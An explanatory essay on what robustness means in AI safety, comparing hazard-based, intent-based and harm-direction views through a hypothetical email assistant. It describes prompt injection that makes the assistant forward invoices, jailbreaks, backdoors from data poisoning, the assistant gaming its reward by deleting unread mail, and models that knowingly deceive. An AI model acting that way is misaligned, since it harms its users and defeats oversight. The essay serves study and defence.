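# Robustness in AI safety: resisting hazards from outside a model, as distinct from the model's own failures

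## What counts as a hazard, and what counts as outside the model

Robustness is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep working acceptably when something disturbs it, such as an attacker's misleading request, a damaged file or an unforeseen situation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also treats robustness as one of four research areas in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards such as adversaries and unusual situations. Alignment research tries to make the systems themselves less hazardous, for instance by removing dishonesty or harmful goals. Monitoring research helps people identify hazards, and systemic safety research deals with dangers in the wider setting, such as malicious applications of AI.

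Under this division, robustness covers a hacker who tricks a model, and alignment covers a model that deceives its users. The division depends on what counts as a hazard and what counts as outside the model, but writers on AI use both terms loosely.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The vocabulary comes from the study of industrial accidents and natural disasters. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to damage from it. In their example of a car journey, driving slower reduces the hazard, taking a less dangerous road reduces exposure, and wearing a seat belt reduces vulnerability. They write risk as the product of all three. Even a very icy road injures nobody if nobody uses it, and a driver wearing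 a seat belt may survive a crash that would kill one without.

Disaster researchers use much the same terms. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, describes exposure as the situation of people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone areas. But human malice is less central to disaster research than to AI safety. The *Hazard* entry in the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's terminology includes dangers that people cause but excludes armed conflict. In AI safety, a person who deliberately tries to make a system fail is a central case. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such a person a threat, meaning a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability.

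The vulnerable party also changes. In the car, the person wearing the seat belt is the one a crash would hurt. When AI researchers speak of a vulnerability, they usually mean a weakness in the AI system, but exploiting it may harm someone else, such as a customer whose records leak.

A hazard can also lie within the system being assessed. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this an inherent hazard and give the example of hazardous materials in a chemical plant. By extension, an inherent model hazard is one that the model itself poses, such as a harmful goal or a tendency to deceive. An external hazard originates outside the model, such as an attacker, a corrupted input or an unusual event. In the car journey, speed is an inherent hazard because it comes from the car and its driver, and ice on the road is an external one. The seat belt helps in a crash caused by either, which shows that a measure that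 reduces vulnerability can work regardless of where the hazard came from.

Definitions of "hazard" vary. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems hold to their safety rules, uses the word only for a source or category of harm, such as violent crime or privacy violation, and calls the technique that brings out the harmful behaviour an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a hazard more broadly, as any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm. Describing robustness as resistance to hazards makes sense only under the broader definition, which counts attacks as hazards.

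### The model and the system around it

To see what "outside" means, suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to handle its email. The assistant reads incoming messages, drafts replies, files invoices, adds appointments to a calendar and clears away messages that need no answer. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so other software passes it the messages and carries out the actions its output specifies.

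People often call the whole system "the model". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents. They found that definitions often left the boundary between model and system unclear. Companies also use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, whereas Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering.

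Sun and colleagues propose defining a model narrowly as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. An AI agent, meaning an AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, is therefore always a system. These definitions apply to the email assistant roughly as follows.

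| Item | In the model? | In the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters and architecture | Yes | Yes |
| A small trained add-on that adapts the model to the firm's style | Yes | Yes |
| The firm's standing instructions (the "system prompt") | No | Unclear |
| The searchable archive of old messages | No | Yes |
| The tools that send mail and write to the calendar | No | Yes |
| A filter that screens messages | Only if it has trained parameters | Yes |
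| An incoming message | No | No |

The standing instructions are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues write that instructions stored with the rest of the configuration can be a core component of the system, but their tables list the system prompt as an input. Their hesitation is understandable, because the firm's instructions and a stranger's message both reach the model as text, and nothing in the parameters guarantees that the model will treat the two differently.

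Data can also fall on either side. Sun and colleagues place training data within the model's scope, because it shapes the parameters, and material that the assistant looks up during use within the system's scope.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other entities form its environment, and the system boundary separates the two. Each component is also a system with its own boundary, so what counts as "outside" depends on which boundary is chosen. The screening filter is outside when an engineer assesses the language model, and inside when the firm assesses its assistant. If the firm assesses its whole way of handling correspondence, the clerk who checks the assistant's work is inside too.

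The same flaw can count as internal or external depending on where the boundary is drawn. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a company called RobotCorp, which uses an AI agent to write and submit software changes. The boundary includes Google's Gemini 2.5 model as RobotCorp has configured it, the scaffold (the code that runs the model and connects it to its tasks), and the agent's permissions. The base Gemini agent, as supplied, belongs to the environment, along with the internet and the law, because RobotCorp vouches only for its configured version. A flaw in the supplied model would therefore seem to be external for RobotCorp, although it is internal for Google.

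Safety documents do not always define what counts as part of the model. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the document lacked a system description that would settle whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Without that description, a reader cannot tell which hazards the argument treats as coming from outside the model.

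The boundary also limits what a test can show. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that evidence about a model cannot by itself establish the robustness of the deployed system, because failures may arise in the data, in other software or in the controls on outputs. One practitioner consulted for the paper said that failures are "rarely isolated to the model". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, argues similarly that unsafe behaviour can emerge from tools, memory and long chains of steps even when the underlying model is well aligned. A system can also be more robust than the model inside it, for example if the email filter catches a malicious message that would have fooled the language model.

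### Three mishaps with the email assistant

Suppose that three things go wrong at the firm, on three different days.

In mishap A, a stranger sends a message that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it and forwards the firm's invoices to the stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model acts against its user or operator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists defences against prompt injection among the priorities for AI agents.

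A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user is the attacker. It is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, as when an employee manipulates the assistant into writing a threatening letter. A plain request for the letter is not a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* separates the two by first recording how a system responds to the plain request, then measuring whether its behaviour gets worse when an adversarial technique changes the wording.

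Attackers can also act before the assistant goes into service. In data poisoning, they tamper with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a signal the attacker has chosen. An assistant with a backdoor might handle the mail correctly for months, then leak invoices when a message contains a certain phrase. A taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

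Mishap B involves no attacker. A new customer writes dates by week number and weekday, a format absent from the assistant's training, and the assistant books the wrong day. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training and those in its use. The assistant may still handle ordinary dates very reliably. Reliability is how consistently a system works correctly under the conditions people expect it to face. Avižienis and colleagues define it as "continuity of correct service".

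Whether the odd date counts as an external hazard also depends on whether the boundary is drawn around the model or the whole system. If the date came from the customer, it came from outside both. But if the firm's own calendar program started writing dates that way after an update, the trouble came from outside the model but inside the system. An engineer who assessed only the model would record an external hazard, while the firm would record a fault in its own software.

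In mishap C, nobody interferes and every message is ordinary. The assistant deletes unread mail because an empty inbox scored well in training. Developers often train a model by scoring many of its outputs and adjusting it towards those that score highly. Scoring by hand is slow, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to do it. If the reward model gives an empty inbox a high score however it was emptied, deleting messages is an easy way to score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term goal misspecification for an objective that imperfectly represents what the developer wanted. It distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that fitted the training data proves wrong on new data.

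Mishap C looks like a failure of alignment, which is the fit between what a model aims at and what its developers or users intend. Definitions differ in emphasis, which affects whether mishap A counts too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and observes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Mishap A is a failure of alignment by that standard, since the firm never intended the assistant to give away its invoices. It may not be one if alignment is judged by goals, because the assistant could have been trying to serve the firm throughout and mistaken a stranger's text for the firm's orders.

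The origin of the trouble also doesn't settle which mishaps are failures of robustness. Mishap A began with a stranger's message, but Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can cause an error only where a vulnerability, which they class as an internal fault, already exists. The message worked only because the assistant had a weakness. Mishap B involved neither an attacker nor a bad goal, and more varied training examples might have prevented it. In mishap C, nothing disturbed the assistant while it was working, but the scores that misled it came from a reward model, which is a separate program.

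Researchers hold four views of robustness that classify these mishaps differently. The first classifies them by whether the hazard comes from outside the model, and the second by whether somebody intended the failure. The third is based on whether the system's behaviour holds steady under a change the assessor has specified, whatever its source. On the fourth view, every successful attack is evidence of a fault in the model itself.

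## The view that robustness reduces vulnerability to hazards

The idea that robustness concerns problems from outside a system predates modern language models. It comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies how far people can rely on computer systems, such as those behind telephone networks and air traffic control. AI safety researchers later expressed a similar idea in terms of risk analysis, describing robustness research as a way to make systems less vulnerable to hazards.

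### Internal and external faults

Avižienis and colleagues describe a breakdown as a chain of fault, error and failure. A fault causes an error, which is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering correct service. In mishap A, the stranger's message was the fault. Its hidden instructions became an error once the email assistant took them for the firm's own, and sending the invoices was the failure. Requiring a clerk to approve every outgoing attachment might have stopped the chain before the failure.

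The taxonomy sorts faults in eight ways, one of which is whether they arise inside or outside the system boundary. A component wearing out is an internal fault. External faults include radiation, power surges, noise on an input line, operators' mistakes and attempts to break in. An attempted break-in counts as external even if the firm's own administrator makes it by exceeding their rights. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack.

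One definition of robustness is "dependability with respect to external faults". Dependability is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A robust system therefore keeps failures caused by external faults within acceptable limits, but it does not have to withstand every attack. An assistant that fails on one hostile message in ten thousand might be robust enough for a small firm but far too weak for a bank. External faults can also occur without an attacker, as when a cosmic ray disturbs a computer's memory.

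In this taxonomy, robustness covers both accidents and attacks because two research communities had converged. Dependability researchers had realized that accidents were only part of their problem. Security researchers, who had concentrated on confidentiality, had realized that they also needed to keep systems running and protect them from tampering.

The taxonomy has no category for a machine with bad goals. The nearest equivalent is a specification fault, in which a system meets its specification but produces an unacceptable result because the specification didn't describe what people wanted. In mishap C, the assistant deleted unread mail because an empty inbox had scored well in training. If its developers built that kind of fault into the assistant, the mishap was not a failure of robustness.

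### Four areas of research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division in machine learning (ML). It proposes the four areas of robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and lists open problems in each.

Hendrycks and colleagues include "Black Swans" among the unusual situations they assign to robustness. These are rare, high-impact events that past experience gives little reason to expect. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Unusual situations can also involve ordinary objects, such as a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. A self-driving car should not stop in all of these cases. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that even models trained on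 vast amounts of driving data were not robust to them.

They criticised much of the research on adversaries for assuming that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an input, such as altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Malicious software, for example, has to get past a detector, but it does not have to look almost identical to a harmless program. They therefore wanted researchers to study attacks that people can see, and kinds of attack that the defender has not met before. They also suggested that work on rare events and work on adversaries might help each other, because an attacker could create an unusual situation or strike during one.

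The other three areas are just as broad. Monitoring includes detecting unusual inputs, getting models to report accurately how sure they are, and searching models for hidden functions, including backdoors. Alignment covers the difficulty of stating human goals and getting a system to pursue them. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The assistant that emptied the inbox by deleting mail similarly scored well without doing what people wanted.

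Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate systemic safety with the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were a dependable technology but misunderstanding and political turmoil brought the world close to catastrophe several times. For AI, they recommend research on computer security and on tools that help leaders make better decisions.

The paper originally called this fourth area "external safety", which can be confusing because attackers who send hostile inputs are also external to the model but belong under robustness. A hacker who misleads the email assistant with a message poses a robustness problem, while one who breaks into the ordinary software on which the assistant runs poses a systemic safety problem.

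### Where the restriction to external hazards comes from

The 2021 paper describes robustness as "withstanding hazards" and does not require that the hazards come from outside the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper uses the same phrase. Its examples are adversaries, unusual situations and Black Swans, most of which come from outside, and it assigns inherent model hazards to alignment. This suggests that robustness deals with external hazards, but neither paper states this as a rule.

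Hendrycks states this view in a post he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The post defines robustness as "reducing vulnerabilities to hazards from sources other than the model itself". It defines alignment as reducing inherent model hazards, which result from models "explicitly or operationally" pursuing the wrong goals. The word "operationally" means that mishap C counts as an alignment problem if the assistant acts as if deleting mail were its goal, even if it doesn't represent that goal internally.

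The two definitions leave out ordinary mistakes. Suppose the assistant reads a message with no tricks in it and adds up an invoice wrongly. The error comes from the model, so it is not a robustness failure, and the assistant was not pursuing a wrong goal, so it is not an alignment failure either. Developers reduce such mistakes by making models more accurate. The post distinguishes this from robustness as well, because higher accuracy on familiar inputs does not necessarily make a model robust.

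Later restatements define robustness more loosely. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to researchers, Hendrycks (2023) described it as withstanding hazards or reducing vulnerabilities inside models, without mentioning where the hazards come from. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, keeps the four areas but moves some of the problems between them. The 2021 paper had placed backdoors under monitoring and the gaming of imperfect measures, as in the cobra story, under alignment, but the textbook discusses both under robustness.

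### The risk equation applied to the email assistant

Hendrycks and Mazeika connect the areas to the equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, which they apply to one hazard at a time. The table shows the connection and gives a measure the firm might take in each area.

| Area | What it reduces | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Train the assistant to ignore instructions hidden in messages |
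| Monitoring | Exposure | Detect suspicious messages and hold them back |
| Alignment | Hazard, if the model itself poses it | Stop rewarding an empty inbox |
| Systemic safety | All three | Help the police to shut down a criminal group |

A footnote in the 2021 paper already contained this idea, using the example of a wet floor. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a fan that dries the floor sooner to systemic safety. People who heed a warning sign reduce their exposure, which corresponds to monitoring. Young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than elderly people, which corresponds to robustness. Alignment has no counterpart in the example because the hazard is a floor, not a model.

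The same is true of hostile email. Alignment research does not reduce the number of criminals. Other measures can reduce external hazards at their source. *Risk Decomposition*, a page on the textbook's website, gives the example of gritting icy roads. In the four-area scheme, equivalent measures for AI mostly belong to systemic safety.

To illustrate how the factors work, suppose attackers send the firm 10,000 hostile messages a year. The firm's filter stops half of them, and 3% of those that reach the assistant succeed. Each success costs the firm $500. The firm then has 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 150 successful attacks a year, which cost it $75,000.

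| Change | Hostile messages | Share that reach the assistant | Share of those that succeed | Successful attacks | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 50% | 3% | 150 | $75,000 |
| The police shut down a criminal group | 6,000 | 50% | 3% | 90 | $45,000 |
| The firm installs a better filter | 10,000 | 10% | 3% | 30 | $15,000 |
| The developer trains the assistant to resist attack | 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 50 | $25,000 |
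| All three | 6,000 | 10% | 1% | 6 | $3,000 |

If we draw the boundary around the model, only the developer's training counts as robustness in this view. The training cuts the attack success rate by two-thirds, which reduces the number of successful attacks by the same proportion. Its dollar value depends on the other defences because the factors multiply. It prevents 100 successful attacks a year with the old filter, but only 20 with the better filter, because fewer hostile messages reach the assistant.

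None of these changes affects mishap C. If the assistant wrongly deletes 40 messages a year because of what it learned to pursue, it will still delete 40 after the police, the filter and the training have cut successful attacks to six. The firm would have to calculate that risk separately, treating the assistant's own tendency as the hazard. Reducing that hazard through better scoring in training would be alignment.

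The firm could also keep backups, so that a deletion would do less damage. Like the seat belt, backups reduce vulnerability wherever the hazard comes from. But under the definition in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, they don't count as a robustness measure against mishap C, because that hazard comes from the model. The restriction to external hazards comes from that definition, not the equation, so someone could accept the equation and reject the restriction.

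### What the calculation leaves out

Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional" and write that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". They do not offer it as a formula for computing a year's losses. Multiplication is legitimate under stricter definitions. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, writes the factors as probabilities, each of which depends on the ones before it:

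P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × P(damage, given the exposure and the hazard)

In the calculation, the 3% is a probability of this last kind. It applies only to hostile messages that get past the filter. Changing the filter changes which messages get through, so the 3% may no longer hold. A better filter might stop mostly crude attacks that would have failed anyway. The number of messages reaching the assistant would then fall by four-fifths, as in the table, but successful attacks would fall by much less.

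Attackers also respond to defences. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that removing vulnerabilities makes attacks harder, so adversaries are less likely to try. If they are right, training the assistant to resist attack would reduce the 10,000 as well as the 3%, and the table understates the value of that training. The factors are easier to separate for natural hazards than for human ones, because ice is just as likely to form on a road when drivers have better tyres.

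It is also unclear whether the $500 belongs to the hazard or to vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika count severity as part of the hazard. The wet-floor footnote instead multiplies a hazard's prevalence by the exposure and by the hazard's harmful effect, which puts the harm in the last factor, next to vulnerability. If the firm let the assistant send only one invoice at a time, each successful attack would cost less, but whether that counts as a smaller hazard or as lower vulnerability depends on which paper the firm follows.

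Treating the damage as fixed also leaves out the rare attack that does enormous damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika are mainly concerned with catastrophes, and they extend the equation by dividing by the ability to cope, or recover from an accident. They write that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would be unlimited. In such cases the equation is of little use for estimating the size of the risk, but researchers can still use it to identify the kinds of work that could reduce it.

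The link between monitoring and exposure is weaker than the table suggests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and reduces risk only if its signals lead to timely action. The filter in the calculation reduces exposure because it blocks messages. A detector that only warned a clerk would leave exposure unchanged, and if the clerk read the warning after the invoices had gone, all 150 attacks would still succeed. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted detectors with few false alarms, because people who receive too many alarms stop heeding them.

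### Different causes and different remedies

The best reason to distinguish robustness from alignment is that progress on one may not help with the other. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system with the wrong objective can be unsafe without any attacker. Even with the right objective, it may encounter a situation that makes it behave wrongly, or an adversary may deceive it or take over the software it runs on. They conclude that safety requires research in all four areas.

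The firm might have to choose between two assistants. One never obeys instructions in a stranger's message but deletes mail to empty the inbox. The other looks after the firm's mail carefully but believes a well-forged message. If a supplier gave both the same overall safety score, the firm could not tell from it which remedy each assistant needed. Training against thousands of hostile messages would help only the assistant that believes forgeries, while better scoring during training would help only the one that deletes mail.

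The two problems may also respond differently to general progress in AI. In the *Pragmatic AI Safety* post, Hendrycks judged that advances in general capabilities barely helped adversarial robustness. At the time, no model matched people's robustness even on simple images of handwritten digits. He expected the same advances to make it harder to keep models from seeking power, since seeking power works better for a more capable model. These judgements were about the models of the day, and much has changed since, but they show why researchers might want to track the two problems separately. The post also reported that numerous researchers were working on adversarial robustness and only a handful on power-seeking, a difference that a single "safety" heading would have hidden.

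Accidents seldom have a single cause, however. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves write that in complex systems it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than to look for a "root cause". Mishap A required a hostile message, an assistant that treated it as genuine, permission to send invoices to strangers and the absence of any check. If the firm files the incident under "external hazard", it may overlook the permission. A defender of the view can reply that the four areas are a way to divide up the work, not to assign blame. In the equation, every loss depends on at least three factors, and a firm can act on all of them.

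Some remedies also protect against both outside hazards and the model's own failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the principle of least privilege, giving a system only the permissions that its task requires. If the assistant could not send attachments outside the firm or delete anything permanently, mishaps A and C would both do much less harm. The argument from different remedies is therefore stronger for changes to the model's training than for limits that engineers place around the model.

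### Layers of defence

No area's remedies are likely to work perfectly, so the four areas are also meant to serve as layers of defence. Engineers often picture such layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes where a protection fails, and an accident gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. Hendrycks and colleagues included such a picture in their 2021 paper and called it highly simplified. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes layered defence as helpful for general-purpose AI, and includes controls outside the model, such as those on training data.

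In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks treated alignment as the layer that should keep a model safe if other controls fail, because an aligned model is inherently less hazardous. For the firm, this might mean an assistant that fails to detect a forged message but still hesitates to send a year's invoices to an unknown address. Alignment would then also lower the success rate of attacks, which is the role of robustness in the risk equation.

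The value of layering safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten weaker ones that each fail 10% of the time. Suppose harm occurs only when all ten fail at once. If they fail independently, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, which is worse than the 1% chance with the single technique.

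Engineers in dependable computing faced this problem decades ago. Avižienis and colleagues explain that engineers can guard against hardware faults by running the same computation on several identical machines, because physical parts tend to break at different times. A reproducible design fault is present in every identical copy, so guarding against it requires separately designed versions.

Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 hostile messages would fool the firm's assistant if they reached it. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, it stops about half of those 300, and 150 attacks succeed, as in the calculation. But suppose the firm built the filter on the same language model as the assistant, and the same tricks fool both. All 300 could then get through. The filter would still stop half of all hostile messages, so it would look as effective as before, but it would prevent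 no successful attacks.

Whether robustness, monitoring and alignment fail independently is partly an empirical question. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven possible reasons for failure and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis was theoretical and covered methods that aim to make a model safe through training and design. They left out monitoring and learning under distribution shift, but considered such approaches promising as further layers because they differ so much from the methods studied. This gives some support to defending in several areas at once, though it does not show how often the areas fail together.

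One of the reasons for failure that Hendrycks and colleagues give could easily affect all four areas. Safety measures cost money or reduce performance, and a developer may be unwilling to accept either. A company in a hurry could skip attack tests, monitoring and retraining all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Boeing took shortcuts on safety to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. This common cause lies in the organisation, so an analysis that looked only at technical weaknesses would miss it.

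*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, objects to the Swiss cheese model because it assumes that failures are random. That assumption is especially doubtful for attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through every layer of defence. The paper favours designs that remove points of hazard altogether, which leaves less risk to control. Safety engineers have long favoured this approach. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Trevor Kletz's 1978 article on the chemical industry, "What you don't have, can't leak", when they define an inherent hazard. For example, an assistant with no access to the invoices could not send them to anyone, even if it was easily fooled or badly trained.

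Hendrycks and Mazeika allow for divisions other than their four areas, and suggest that much of safety research would also fit under AI security, transparency and machine ethics. They define AI security as helping models cope with adversaries, so this division would separate adversaries from unfamiliar inputs, which robustness groups together. Mishap B, with its unfamiliar date format, is a robustness problem in the four-area scheme but not an AI security problem, because nobody was trying to make the assistant fail.

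## The view that intent, not location, is the dividing line

Hendrycks's definition of robustness groups a forged message with an unfamiliar date format, because both reach the model from outside. Many security researchers would separate the two, because they care less about where a problem came from than about whether someone intended the system to fail.

Older industries have long made this distinction. Airlines meet safety rules by maintaining their aircraft and following flight procedures, and security rules by screening passengers and locking cockpit doors. Nuclear negotiators also treat accidents and malicious acts separately. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn that rules written for one can miss the other. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for safety risks in medical devices, but in 2014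 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cyberattacks.

The terms "safety" and "security" are less settled than the practice. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared how English-speaking engineers define the two terms in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Cisco (2025) reported the same problem among people who work on AI.

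### Random noise and a deliberate forger

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. AI safety is a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is its ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A secure system preserves confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its secrets), integrity (they cannot tamper with it) and availability (they cannot stop it from working).

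They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might change the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives and compares his result with the checksum.

In a much simplified version, the checksum is the sum of the digits. Alice sends the account number 4725 with the checksum 18. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, Bob receives 4125, whose digits add up to 12, and he knows something went wrong. Now suppose an adversary, Eve, intercepts the message and replaces the account number with her own, 9316, and the checksum with 19. Bob's calculation gives 19, so he accepts the number and pays Eve. Real checksums use more elaborate arithmetic, but Eve can do that too, because the method is public.

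To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the account number, but without the key she cannot calculate the code for the altered message.

The example shows that a defence can catch nearly all accidental errors and no deliberate ones, because Eve, unlike noise, alters the message with the checksum in mind. Qi and colleagues point out that even if a failure would happen by accident only once in a million times, an attacker may be able to trigger it every time. This is one reason security researchers prefer to measure the worst case rather than the average.

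A defence against attackers can also protect a firm from accidents without separate measures. The keyed code, for example, would also reveal random noise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues similarly that defences built to withstand an adversary should also prevent harm from mistakes. But this does not always hold for trained models. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attackers' inputs, can make the model less accurate on ordinary ones. They also cite a study that found a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural distribution shifts.

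If intent is the dividing line, robustness is split between safety and security. Lin and colleagues place robustness to natural distribution shift under safety, comparing it to a building that withstands storms, and adversarial robustness under security, comparing it to a tamper-proof lock. Misaligned objectives also fall under safety, because nobody intended them. On this view, the assistant's trouble with an unfamiliar date (mishap B) and its habit of deleting unread mail (mishap C) are both safety problems, while the stranger's hidden instructions (mishap A) are a security problem.

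US research funders have drawn a similar line. Qi and colleagues report that the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems listed robustness among its aims but excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. The defence research agency DARPA ran a separate programme on resisting deception. A researcher whose method helped against both odd dates and forged messages might have had to describe it as two projects. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such methods exist.

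### The direction of the harm

Qi and colleagues also distinguish safety from security, but they start from the direction of harm. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security work tries to protect the system from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. They treat intent as a further difference, because security researchers usually assume an attacker and safety researchers have mostly studied accidents.

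A single incident can involve harm in both directions. In mishap A, the stranger took control of the assistant, which was a security failure, and the assistant then gave away the firm's invoices, which was a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe a real example. A researcher showed that hidden instructions could make Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce a link that, if clicked, would send the user's chat history to an attacker.

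The direction of harm also helps with a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics had argued that jailbreaks were of little practical concern because a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb were too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail, the protections that make a model refuse such requests, is itself a critical property of the system, so security has failed if an attacker can break it, even if the resulting harm is moderate. They argue that studying guardrails this way prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers could do more damage.

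Suppose an employee uses a jailbreak to make the firm's assistant write a rude limerick it should have refused. Nobody is hurt, but the same technique might later produce a threatening letter. The security view gives the firm a reason to fix the weakness now. It is less help in deciding what to fix first, because any broken guardrail counts as a failure, whatever it protected, so the firm also needs an estimate of the harm.

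Qi and colleagues argue that a successful jailbreak shows a defence is weak against attackers, but not that it is useless. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs still reduce accidental harm. The researchers therefore recommend judging these measures separately with and without an adversary. Developers had not always done so. In Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to attacks on AI.

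Some accidents fit neither of their definitions. If a power surge corrupts the assistant's parameters and the firm notices before using it, something outside the assistant has damaged it, but no malicious outsider was involved. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by location, so they count the surge as an external fault, which robustness covers.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues also consider intent, but they allow that the AI system itself may have bad intentions. They group risks by features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent", because different actors call for different precautions. Their paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, but they apply this grouping to harms from AI in general.

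| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user deliberately instructs the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | The system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | A short series of outputs directly does harm, but the system did not know that they would have consequences the developer did not intend | An agent overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance |
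| Structural risks | Harm arises from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it | Societies hand over decisions to AI until people gradually lose control |

The fourth area comes from an earlier article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that dividing risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm. Their example was European railways before the First World War. By one account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which made war more likely even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

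Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, the two areas with an adversary. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They therefore think that whether a risk involves an adversary affects both how much effort it deserves and what kind of precaution it needs.

A remedy for a misaligned model can help a malicious user, so it matters which of them is the adversary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what people want more faithfully may also do so for a malicious person. They think alignment need not have this effect in principle, and recommend robustness, technical controls on AI systems and good governance to reduce the danger.

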